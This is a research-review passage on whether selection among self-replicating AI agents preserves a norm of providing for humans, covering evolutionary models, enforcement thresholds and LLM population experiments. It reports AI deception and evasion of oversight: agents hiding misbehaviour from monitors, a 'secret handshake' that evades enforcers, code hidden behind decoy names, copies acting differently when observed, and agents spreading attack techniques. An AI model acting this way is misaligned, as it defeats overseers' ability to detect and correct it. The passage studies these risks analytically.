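Chassang's runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, give some support to this explanation. Humans' share rose from 16.9 per cent with unconditional sharers to 25.2 per cent with enforcers, although the proportion of successful trades fell only from 86 to 84 per cent. A constitution that mentioned humans as often but never told farms to refuse a trade would help separate the two effects.

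The advantage of recursive over ordinary enforcement is even less certain. In a single run with gpt-5-mini, recursive enforcers gave humans 4,319 units of beer and ordinary enforcers gave 3,320. When the model rewrote only slots that already held a principle, ordinary enforcers gave more, with 4,255 units compared with 3,792 from recursive enforcers.

Chassang chose high death and mutation rates so that the simulation would need less computation. A higher death rate speeds up selection, but when agents rewrite their principles more often, selection has more mutants to remove. If real agents revised their principles less often relative to how fast they multiplied, enforcement could last much longer than it did in the simulation.

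There is some evidence that real agents lose safeguards as they revise themselves. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let personal assistants rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or skills after ordinary tasks. In nearly all comparisons, these assistants then completed more tasks than assistants that could not revise themselves. They also made mistakes that the others avoided, such as carrying a habit from one task into another and disclosing access details that the recipient did not need. The study deliberately searched for such failures, so its results can't be used to set a mutation rate.

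Another limitation is that all 100 farms ran on the same language model. If gpt-6-luna misread a rule or was inclined to be generous, this affected every farm. Chassang repeated the experiment with other models, but each run used only one, so farms never had to judge partners that ran on a different model.

### When agents can do without partners

In the farming game, each farm has one possible partner per round. This makes exclusion unusually severe, because a selfish farm that is refused can't look for another selfish farm to trade with.

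Suppose farms whose trade fell through could try once more among themselves. If 1 per cent of farms in a large population of recursive enforcers are selfish, nearly all the failed trades are between an enforcer and a selfish farm, so about half the farms that try again are selfish. A selfish farm then has an even chance of meeting another selfish farm. Its fitness rises from 0.01 to about 0.505, while the enforcers' is just under 0.5, so selfish farms spread. With c at 0.1, selfish farms would need four further tries to spread, instead of one. Enforcement is thus much more robust when providing for humans takes a small share of output, or when partners are hard to find.

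A selfish farm that grew both crops would not need a trading partner. Its fitness would be 1, twice that of a recursive enforcer, and other farms could not reduce it by refusing to trade. Chassang accepts that enforcement can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated and integrated.

Economists disagree about whether AI will have this effect. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how firms might concentrate if AI agents lowered their marginal costs, for example because the agents' work generated data for improving the agents. If AI also made it cheaper to maintain unrelated skills within one firm, an economy of many specialised firms could suddenly become one of a few large firms active in many industries. *The Headless Firm* (2026) instead predicts that cheaper coordination will let firms hand work to specialised agents in competitive markets, but nobody has yet tested this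 hypothesis against long-run data on firm size.

Trade between agents could continue even if a few companies supplied all the language models. Chassang points out that agents running on the same model can still be separate, with their own principles and reasons to trade.

Refusing to trade also does not stop ideas from spreading. Chassang acknowledges that there is no evidence that agents made full copies of themselves in the attack on Hugging Face. But they passed on goals and techniques through their message board, and later agents accepted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how the test was scored. An agent could refuse every deal with a selfish agent and still adopt its principles after reading them.

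### When humans still control the electricity

Humans have no control in Chassang's model, but keeping some control may not be enough to protect them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own the firms and the electricity, and can unplug any machine. A machine's software determines how the machine divides its output between new machines and goods for people. The machine copies this software onto every machine it builds.

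An efficient machine builds one replacement for itself and uses the rest of its electricity to make goods. A mutant that builds slightly more than one copy will spread unless firms give it less electricity, so whether it spreads depends on how well firms can recognise it.

If firms can identify every machine's software perfectly, the market can set the price of overproducing mutants at zero. Firms then lose money by running them long enough to build extra copies, so the mutants don't spread. Recognising mutants wouldn't be enough if all machines sold for the same price, because firms would give them equal amounts of electricity and the mutants would take over.

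If firms can't distinguish machines at all, the only stable outcome is that machines build nothing but machines and people get no goods.

In the intermediate case, firms see a noisy measure of how many copies a machine built. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 copies in either direction, and its probability density falls steadily to zero as the error approaches that limit. Suppose firms scrap all the copies whenever the measured number is too high to have come from an efficient machine. If a mutant builds 1 per cent too many copies, firms catch it 0.5 per cent of the time. It leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, successors on average, so it spreads. A mutant that builds 2 per cent too many leaves slightly fewer than one successor on average. More precise measurement reduces the excess at which a mutant can still spread, but not to zero.

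Ely and Szentes prove that, however small the error, people again get nothing in the only stable outcome. Small deviations cause this, as they did when farms could drop from 50 to 40 per cent without losing a partner. Chassang's proof avoids this problem because his switches have no intermediate settings and farms always see them correctly.

The theorem holds only if large errors become vanishingly rare near the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 copies were equally likely, firms would catch the 1 per cent mutant 5 per cent of the time. The mutant would then leave only about 0.96 successors, and firms that scrapped its copies could eliminate it.

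Firms in the model also judge each machine only by its own measurement. If they could trace which machines shared the same software, they could average the results. With the first pattern of errors, the average error over 10,000 machines would usually be less than 0.001 copies, so a 1 per cent excess would be obvious. A government could also limit the total number of machines without having to identify the mutants. But both remedies require humans to control the electricity, and in the farming game they have already lost that control.

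## Whether an early majority of preservers could lock in the norm

While people still control which agents run, they could make nearly all of them recursive enforcers. In the farming game, such a majority can drive out a few selfish mutants without human help. How long the majority lasts depends on its size, how often mutants appear and whether many appear at once.

### How many enforcers the norm needs

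Recursive enforcers and selfish farms each complete trades only with their own kind. If enforcers make up a share x of the population, an enforcer's fitness is (1 − c)x and a selfish farm's is 1 − x. Enforcers therefore do better when

x > 1/(2 − c)

With c at 0.5, they need more than two thirds of the population, and even when c is tiny they need just over half.

Near this threshold, small differences in the starting share of enforcers decide the outcome. With c at 0.5 and new farms replacing all the old ones each generation, a population that starts with 70 per cent enforcers rises to 99.6 per cent after five generations, while one that starts with 65 per cent falls to 16 per cent.

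An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures that lead to it. Unconditional sharers have no basin, because they decline however large their initial majority. Recursive enforcers have one, but it is always smaller than the selfish farms' basin.

### Repeated mutation and the long run

Enforcers recover from a single invasion if it leaves them above the threshold. If mutants keep appearing, an unlucky run of them could eventually push enforcers below it. In 1993, the economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, published ways to analyse this. Their models assume a finite population in which agents mutate with a small probability in every period, and are used to calculate the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not vanish as the mutation rate approaches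 zero.

Chassang applies this test to a population of N farms in which one farm dies at a time and mutation is equally likely in both directions. When mutations are rare, nearly all farms are of one type nearly all the time, and the population switches only when a mutant's descendants take over. The probabilities of a takeover are

- 1/(2 − c)^(N − 1) for one selfish farm among enforcers, and
- [(1 − c)/(2 − c)]^(N − 1) for one enforcer among selfish farms.

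Enforcers' long-run share of the time is therefore

(1 − c)^(N − 1) / [1 + (1 − c)^(N − 1)]

| Cost c | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 12% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 1 per cent | 45% | 27% | 0.004% |
| One billionth | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Enforcement does not improve these figures. It makes takeovers rarer by the same factor in both directions, so the ratio between the two takeover probabilities stays the same. Farms that share and trade with everyone would therefore be just as common in the long run.

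But it greatly increases how long the norm lasts. With c at 0.5 and N at 100, a selfish mutant has an even chance of taking over a population of unconditional sharers. Among recursive enforcers, its chance is about 4 in 10^18. If one selfish mutant appeared every second, and each died out or took over before the next arrived, the norm would last about 9 billion years on average. For people who depend on the norm, how long it lasts matters more than its long-run share.

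The norm would end much sooner if few units multiply independently. With 20 model families instead of 100 farms, a selfish mutant has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of taking over, so one mutant a month would end the norm after about 185 years on average. The norm would then be very unlikely to return, because even with only 20 families, a lone enforcer's chance of taking over a selfish population is less than one in a billion.

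### When mutants arrive faster than selection removes them

These waiting times assume that mutations are rare. If they are frequent, selfish farms accumulate and can trade with one another. Suppose that a fraction u of enforcers turns selfish each generation, none turns back, and the population is so large that luck averages out. A majority of enforcers can then last only if

u ≤ 1 − 2[√(2 − c) − 1]/(1 − c)

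This limit is about 10 per cent when c is 0.5, 16 per cent when c is 0.1, and 17 per cent when c is tiny.

Random rewriting in Chassang's simulation may have exceeded this limit. Only 40 of the 100 farms died in each round, which slowed selection and lowered the limit to about 4.3 per cent a round with c at 0.5. The rewriting overwrote one of the recursive enforcers' three rules about sharing and trading partners in about 7.5 per cent of farms. If every such farm had turned selfish, the norm would have collapsed even in an infinite population. This calculation overstates the pressure, because many farms that lost a rule kept sharing something.

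Unequal mutation rates also matter when mutations are rare. With c at 1 per cent and N at 100, enforcers' long-run share falls from 27 per cent under equal rates to 0.4 per cent if farms are 99 times as likely to lose the norm as to gain it. Chassang considers equal rates optimistic, but notes that language models might sometimes reintroduce a lost rule about humans unprompted, because their training data includes discussions of business ethics and charitable giving.

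### Enforcers that adapt to their numbers

Because recursive enforcers do worst when in the minority, Chassang proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which share and exclude only when they are numerous. In his example, they trade with everyone until they make up half the population, after which they trade only with their own kind. They begin to share with humans at 85 per cent of the population and reach the full share of 0.5 at 95 per cent.

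| Pragmatic enforcers' share of farms | Beer they give to humans | Their fitness | A selfish farm's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 25% | 0.675 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.495 | 0.01 |

Pragmatic enforcers never do worse than selfish farms. Chassang proves that when this is so, and mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions, a population of any size consists only of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. In his example, the share of time is much higher. With 100 farms, a lone pragmatic enforcer has a nearly 2 per cent chance of taking over a selfish population, which is about 10^26 times the chance of a lone selfish farm taking over a population of pragmatic enforcers.

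Mutation can still defeat the enforcers if it is frequent and removes their rules more often than it creates them. When enforcers make up less than half of the population, they have no advantage over selfish farms, so selection doesn't replace the ones that lose their rules.

Chassang also tested the idea with language-model agents in the same set-up as his other simulations. The written constitution set more generous terms than the theory, under which farms were to return at least 50 per cent of their beer if their partner was committed to sharing, and 30 per cent otherwise. Farms also learned what share of all beer humans had received in the previous round. If that share was above 40 per cent, they applied all their trading restrictions, and if it was below, they required only that a partner give humans something.

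Pragmatic enforcers gave humans 33.0 per cent of the beer over the whole run (4,334 units), compared with 26.7 per cent (3,472 units) from recursive enforcers. Chance alone would produce a gap in units that large about 5 per cent of the time. Sharing still declined, but it stayed higher than under the other constitutions throughout. Pragmatic enforcers also gave humans the most in runs with two other language models, 4,741 units with Qwen3-8B and 5,294 in a single run with gpt-5-mini.

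The simulation does not test the proof directly, because farms that give away 30 per cent do worse than selfish ones when they are in the minority. Extra reminders of humans, including the report about sharing every round, may again have kept some farms generous without selection.

### What happens to humans in the meantime

Under the theoretical rule, humans receive nothing whenever pragmatic enforcers make up less than 85 per cent of the population. If the enforcers fall to 60 per cent, selection takes three generations to bring them back above 85. People could wait that long if a generation lasted an hour, but if it lasted six months, those who relied on the agents for food would starve. If the enforcers fall below half, recovery depends on luck and could take far longer.

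The proof measures only the time that agents spend in each state, so a lapse counts as temporary even if no humans survive it. Pausing the supply of luxuries would do little harm, but if agents stopped sparing or protecting humans, humans could die before the norm returned. Agents could cause a lapse by miscounting. If enforcers made up 95 per cent of the population but estimated their share at 84 per cent, they would all stop giving.

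A less dangerous design would always give and make only the refusals conditional. Suppose such farms always gave humans 10 per cent but excluded selfish farms only once the giving farms made up half the population. By Chassang's method, with 100 farms and rare, symmetric mutation, the giving farms would dominate nearly all of the time in the long run. Refusing trades puts a small minority at a far greater disadvantage than giving 10 per cent does. But if the farms always gave 50 per cent, they would dominate only about 7 per cent of the time.

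Continued giving makes recovery slower. One farm of this kind, giving 10 per cent, would have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of taking over 100 selfish farms, while a pragmatic enforcer that gave nothing while in the minority would have a chance of nearly 2 per cent. Among 1,000 farms, the giving farm's chance would be about 1 in 10^25. A large population would hardly ever lose the norm, but if it did, it would probably never regain it.

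### Tipping points in experiments

Experiments confirm that a large enough minority can overturn an established norm. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) divided 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, gaining money if they matched and losing it if they didn't. Once each group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

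All five minorities below 25 per cent failed, including the largest, which was 21 per cent. On average, only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. All five minorities between 25 and 31 per cent succeeded, and at least 72 per cent of the others adopted the name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate separated success from failure. Centola and colleagues caution that 25 per cent is not universal. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues showed that measurable features of a population predict its tipping point.

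Language-model populations vary much more. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a similar game with two letters. Populations that started without a convention settled on one letter more often than the other, although single agents showed no clear preference at first. The researchers then started populations with full agreement on either letter and added agents committed to the other one.

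| Model | Population | Committed agents needed against the favoured letter | Committed agents needed against the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In Llama 3.1 populations, agreement on the less favoured letter collapsed even when no agents were committed to the other letter. An early majority of preservers could therefore be very secure or barely secure, depending on whether the underlying model is biased towards or against preserving humans. Testing single agents might not reveal that bias.

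Later work found similar variation in larger populations. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the critical share settles at a fixed value as a population grows. For one pair of conventions, that share was 3 per cent in one direction and over 63 per cent in the other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents with behaviour taken from four language models. For most models, a minority could overturn a convention more easily when each agent dealt with a limited set of others than when any agent could meet any other. Chassang's farms meet at random, so his results may overstate how secure a majority would be. In a separate circle of ten farms with c at 0.5, four selfish farms would be enough to overturn the norm there.

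Experiments with names and letters are a poor guide to a norm about humans, because either choice works equally well once everyone makes it. The minorities in these experiments also never switched, whereas selection removes selfish mutants that find no partners.

The farming game can include a committed minority if somebody restarts selfish farms whenever they fail. With c at 0.5, a permanent selfish group of just over 10 per cent would eventually destroy an enforcing majority, while restoring the norm in a selfish population would take a permanent enforcing group of about 27 per cent. With c at 0.1, the figures are about 16 and 19 per cent. If humans could still keep a fifth of all agents running as enforcers, they might therefore be able to rescue a norm this undemanding after it had failed.

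### What could hold a majority in place

The surest way to keep a majority is to stop mutants from appearing. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future, and could support institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim this would be possible for a wide variety of values, including indifference to humans. Locked copies in Harris's theory could likewise preserve indifference as well as a human-preserving disposition.

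Digital storage makes accidental loss easy to prevent. Suppose each stored copy of a rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption per generation, and the agent keeps three copies and restores the majority version. It then loses the rule about three times in a million generations. With seven copies, it loses the rule less than once in 20 billion generations. That would be reliable enough for the patient preservers in the space race, which had to keep an unused instruction for 500 million generations.

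Most of the changes in Chassang's simulation were deliberate revisions, and a backup does not help if an agent revises every copy. Agents that never revised anything would avoid this problem, but they couldn't record which seeds grew best. It would be better to lock only the rules about humans and let agents revise the rest. Even then, a changed model might interpret the locked rules differently.

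An agent that cares about humans has a reason to check that its successors do too. These checks can be imperfect if other agents enforce the norm. In the simulation, catching half of the lost rules would have cut the rate of loss from 7.5 to about 3.8 per cent a round, just below the estimated limit of 4.3 per cent. In a very large population, enforcers would then settle at about 88 per cent of the population. Without enforcement, checking successors only slows the decline. Agents save effort by skipping the checks, so partners would have to demand proof of checking as part of the norm.

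Enforcement would also help a single authority that controls copying. Without enforcement, one lineage of non-preservers that escapes inspection eventually dominates. Among recursive enforcers, such a lineage can't find enough partners to grow while the enforcers remain above their threshold. The authority could then miss some lineages, as long as they needed to trade with others and did not together become too numerous.

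But an authority that controls all copying can also remove the norm everywhere at once. For the norm to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk of the authority abandoning it would have to stay below about 1 in 1.4 million per year. Competition between agents would not reduce that risk, because no independent lineage would be left to replace an authority that had stopped caring about humans.

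## Whether agents can tell preservers from imitators

In the farming game, each farm sees its partner's principles before it trades, and the partner follows them. Suppose instead that a farm displays an enforcer's full constitution and then keeps all its beer. No enforcer refuses to trade with it, so its fitness is 1, while an enforcer's is 1 − c. These are the baseline payoffs again, so preservers decline however large their majority.

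Repayment by humans and reputation among agents have the same weakness. They sustain providing for humans only if

(a preserver's chance of the benefit − an imitator's chance) × benefit > c

This extends Lo and Zhao's condition for rewards to cases where evaluators misjudge one type more often than the other. If the benefit is 0.2 and c is 0.1, preservers do better than imitators when 95 per cent of preservers and 40 per cent of imitators receive the benefit, but worse when 50 per cent of imitators receive it.

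Exclusion from trade can work despite more mistakes, because a refused farm loses everything it would have made. If enforcers never refuse one another by mistake, they do better than rare imitators as long as they catch an imitator in more than a fraction c of its trades, or 10 per cent when c is 0.1. But if a refused imitator can try a second enforcer that hasn't heard of the refusal, each has to catch it about 32 per cent of the time. Mistaken refusals also raise the threshold. If each enforcer wrongly turns away 5 per cent of its fellow enforcers, and nobody gets a second try, the threshold is about 19 per cent when c is 0.1 and about 10 per cent even when c is almost zero.

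### Green beards

Biologists know this problem from the green-beard effect. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them recognise and favour others who have it. Richard Dawkins named the effect in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), using the example of a gene that makes its carriers grow a green beard and be kind to anyone else with one. Such a gene can spread even among unrelated individuals, because its carriers help others who carry copies of it.

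In 1998, Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported a real case in the red fire ant. In colonies with several queens, the egg-laying queens carry one copy of a gene variant called b. Workers that carry b recognise queens without it, apparently by smell, and kill them. Killing these queens benefits the variant by removing its rivals, much as refusing to trade with selfish farms benefits enforcers.

A false beard is a mutation that keeps the mark but removes the helping behaviour. Its carriers receive help without giving any, so they spread until the beard no longer identifies helpers. Fire ants are partly protected from this because b belongs to a block of hundreds of genes that ants inherit together, so the smell is hard to separate from the behaviour.

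Recursive enforcement resembles a green beard, because an enforcer favours partners that share its rule. But software has no equivalent of the ants' block of genes unless somebody builds one. An agent can quickly copy a rival's published principles without the code that implements them.

Agents could also use such a mark to favour one another while giving humans nothing, which would save them c.

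### Visible and hidden preferences

Economists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which selection acts on agents' preferences. Agents act on their preferences, but they multiply according to the resources they gain. A preference that looks wasteful can help an agent gain more resources if others can see it.

Suppose two agents can gain 10 from a deal, and one proposes how to divide it. A responder that cares only about its own payoff accepts an offer of 1. A responder that would rather lose the deal than take less than 5 receives 5 if the proposer knows this. If the proposer can't see that preference, and nearly all other responders accept 1, the proposer offers 1, and the responder refuses and gets nothing.

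An agent could similarly insist that its partners provide for humans. If the deal is worth 0.2 to a partner and providing takes 0.1, a partner that sees the agent insists on this and can adapt will provide. The insistent agent then keeps the deal, so insisting doesn't lower its fitness. But it doesn't gain from what its partner gives to humans, and its own giving still lowers its fitness. Giving raises its fitness overall only if enough of its partners insist on it too.

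Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analysed both cases in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in resources, meaning no agent could gain more resources by acting differently. Hidden concern for humans fails this test whenever an agent could stop providing for them without losing anything.

When preferences are visible, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the agents more on average. This is better for cooperation, but the average counts only the agents' payoffs. Agents that all give up c would have more if they all kept it, so providing for humans fails this test as well.

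Chassang's recursive enforcers avoid this result because they refuse any partner whose principles fall short of their own, however that partner behaves in the trade. The agents in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model have preferences only about how the two players act. Chassang takes from this literature the idea that visible preferences can work as commitments. He says designers can choose how visible an AI agent's preferences are, whereas biology limits this in animals.

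### The secret handshake

Visibility can also help the wrong agents. In 1990, the economist Arthur Robson described how mutants could enter a settled population using a "secret handshake", a signal that the residents don't recognise. In a population of defectors, the mutants defect against residents and cooperate with anyone who returns the signal. They do as well against residents as the residents themselves do, and better against one another, so they spread. Their success may be temporary, because a later mutant can give the signal and then defect.

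Robson's mutants use a handshake to bring cooperation to a population that lacks it. Among enforcers, the same handshake would undermine concern for humans. Suppose each farm can see how much beer its partner gives away, so an ordinary imitator would be caught. A mutant with the handshake gives humans the full share whenever it trades with an enforcer, but when it meets another mutant, both keep everything and no enforcer sees it.

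When c is 0.5 and mutants make up 1 per cent of the population, a mutant's average fitness is 0.505 and an enforcer's is 0.5. The mutants spread slowly at first because they rarely meet one another, but they reach half the population after about 107 generations. When c is 0.1, this takes about 930 generations. No majority of enforcers, however large, can stop them unless the enforcers can detect the signal or read the rule behind it.

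Preservers can't use a handshake to enter a selfish population in the same way. Selfish farms already trade with everyone, so preservers that recognise one another have nothing extra to offer, and they still give up c.

### Reading another agent's code

Software agents might be able to solve the problems of both imitators and handshakes, because one program can read another before dealing with it. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code and then chooses an action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs such that no player could do better by replacing only its own.

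The simplest example uses the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player earns nothing. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so both earn 3. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither has reason to switch. An imitator cannot pass as a cooperator here because each program reads the code the other actually runs.

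If programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, a single changed character can end cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested a looser rule in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They asked pairs of agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that judged how similar the other program was to their own. Although the agents wrote their programs separately, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

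A looser rule depends on understanding the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave 12 language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Models made more mistakes on programs that made random choices. Newer models may well read code better, but the programs in this test were short, averaging 76 lines.

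### Which programs spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then examined which kinds of agent would spread if agents could read one another's code. All the agents ran on the language model Kimi-K2 and were told to maximise their score. Cooperative agents were also told to avoid deceiving or harming their opponents, and deceptive agents were told to mislead opponents when this helped. A third type received neither of these extra instructions.

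In the main experiment, each pair of agents played ten rounds. In each round, both agents wrote a new program, and the two programs played a ten-step game. Before writing, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and all earlier results. The experiment used two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

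For the evolutionary test, the researchers recorded the average score of each type against every other and put these scores into the replicator equation.

| Type | Coin Game | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Dies out | Stable once common |
| Deceptive | Dies out | Stable once common |
| Payoff-maximising | Takes over from every mixture | Not a stable end state |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the starting mixture therefore determines whether cooperative or deceptive agents prevail. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did well there because simple reciprocal strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move, are easy to write and hard to exploit. Comparable strategies for the Coin Game must handle movement and position, which are harder to express in a program.

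Some agents were deceptive even though their opponents could read their code, but they didn't substantially outscore those opponents in the main experiment. One agent planned to look a move ahead in the Coin Game and hide this behind innocuous names and a decoy function that would never run. The program it submitted used some of those names but left out the decoy. Programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round, and later programs mostly responded to how the opponent had behaved.

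This is only indirect evidence about preservers. The cooperative agents helped opponents that could help them in return, and neither game included humans who needed anything. The types differed in their instructions but not necessarily in their behaviour, so a population of "deceptive" agents might still cooperate most of the time. The agents did not evolve during the experiment, since the replicator equation used fixed average scores and had no mutants that could combine a cooperative appearance with selfish behaviour.

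### When selection rewards appearances

When evaluators can't directly read what an agent will do, selection may favour agents that deceive them. Harris models programs with two traits, real usefulness and skill at deceiving human evaluators, and assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of the two traits' contributions. Suppose usefulness can add at most 1 and deception at most 0.3. If fitness has an upper limit and programs sometimes produce locked copies, the population approaches the maximum fitness of 1.3, which requires both traits to be at their maximum. Selection therefore produces agents that are both very useful and very deceptive.

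A program that is really useful to humans may therefore still be dishonest. But the proof assumes that the traits vary independently and that a program can have any amount of both. If providing for humans and faking it drew on the same resources, selection would favour whichever increased fitness more per unit of resource. Imitation could then displace real provision, whereas in Harris's model the two exist together.

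Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Agents might still exploit flaws in the test, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. Such criteria are easier to apply to providing than to sparing, because an automatic count can measure how much food an agent delivered but not whether it would leave people alone if it no longer needed them.

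Harsher penalties do not reliably make up for poor evaluation. Lo and Zhao point out that evaluators who make mistakes also penalise some agents that really help, while agents that put their effort into looking helpful escape. Beyond some point, a stronger penalty hurts real helpers more than imitators, and selection favours apparent compliance. If evaluation is poor enough, or imitation easy enough, no penalty can make selection favour real help over all the alternatives.

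Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models continued the misbehaviour but hid it. This happened while training one kind of model, without competition between lineages, but the cause was the same, a penalty on what the evaluator could see.

The population may then look almost entirely helpful until the penalties end. Helpfulness can fall after that without any agent changing its disposition or waiting for an opportunity, because the imitators were never preservers.

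### What published principles and weights reveal

Developers already publish some of what partners would need to know. Chassang cites Anthropic, which has released a detailed constitution for its Claude models. But he notes that it is harder to check whether an agent applies its constitution to every important decision, and that a full check might require firms to reveal internal information and trade secrets.

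If an agent publishes its model's weights, its partners can run the model themselves and test it in situations they choose. But a neural network, unlike a short program, has no line of code that shows whether it will spare humans, and its behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. The agent could also publish one set of weights and run another. Trusted hardware might prove which weights are running, but partners would still have to predict how the model will behave.

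Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge one another by their choices in particular situations. This makes imitation harder, because an imitator must actually provide for humans whenever it is watched. The method is poor at detecting rare failures. If an agent neglects humans in one case in a thousand, a partner that sees 100 random cases has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and needs about 3,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance. Partners could collect that many quickly by pooling the records of identical copies, though this fails if the copies behave differently when they detect an observer.

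An agent's record is most informative about whether it provides for humans, because agents do this continually and the recipients can confirm it. A record shows whether an agent protects humans only if somebody has attacked them, and whether it spares them only if it could have gained by harming them and gotten away with it. Before agents have had that opportunity, those that would spare humans and those that wouldn't can have identical records.

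## What populations of language-model agents do under selection

Researchers can have AI agents play games for resources in a setting that rewards selfishness, then observe how they behave and which kinds spread. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users whose AI assistants play on their behalf. Users compare results and tend to switch to the assistants of those who did better.

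### Which attitudes spread among 512 users

Each user chooses a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, either Collective, which puts the group's welfare first, or Selfish, which puts the agent's own welfare first. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game, first in words and then as short programs. A user who copies another user adopts their model and attitude, then draws a new program at random from those the model wrote for that attitude.

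The users play one of three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the *public goods* game, which follows the standard form, the pool doubles.
- In the *collective risk* game, everyone gains 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and those who withhold keep an extra unit.
- In the *common resource* game, players harvest a stock that regrows, but is gone for good if everyone harvests heavily while it is full.

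Players learn how many others cooperated but not which ones, so they can't punish or exclude anyone.

After four games, each user looks at one other user and may copy them. Selection is mild. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, users copy someone who did 0.1 better 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who did equally well. Occasionally, a mutation changes a user's model or attitude. Willis and colleagues ran each case 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled between the lowest and highest possible totals.

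| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Mutation from Selfish to Collective is as likely as the reverse, so about half of users would be Collective if attitude did not affect selection. Collective users exceeded half in only one case, the common resource game in groups of four, and even there selection hardly favoured the attitude itself. In that case, Collective users of Gemini made up 43 per cent of the population and Selfish users of Gemini 41 per cent. Gemini spread because its strategies did well in small groups under either attitude.

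In groups of 64, the Selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini ended up with 65 per cent of users in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk game.

Group size matters partly because a player in the public goods game recovers half of its own contribution in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to selection between groups. Groups containing only Collective users can earn far more than Selfish ones, but they are much rarer when groups are large. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four contains only Collective users, compared with about one in 18 billion billion groups of 64.

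Neither effect would help agents that provide for humans, because nothing they gave away would return to them or their group. If the pool went to people outside the group, Collective users would probably decline in groups of four as well.

### Cooperation passed on as advice

An earlier experiment gave a more hopeful result for one model. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a donor game for 12 rounds. In each round, half the agents decided how much to give to a partner they had never met, and the partner received double. Donors saw how much their partner had given in the previous round, how much the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

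Vallinder and Hughes ran a selection experiment for ten generations, five times per model, with a single model in each run. The six richest agents survived each generation. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores as inherited advice and wrote their own strategies. In a second version, donors could also spend resources to destroy twice that amount of a partner's resources.

| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Encounters with punishment | Average resources with punishment available |
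|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose in three of five runs | 0.06% | Higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Little lasting change, some crashes | 14.29% | Much lower |
| GPT-4o | Fell in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

Claude agents did better when they could punish one another, although they rarely did. The threat of punishment may explain the improvement, but results also varied widely between runs. Gemini agents punished so often that they made one another poorer.

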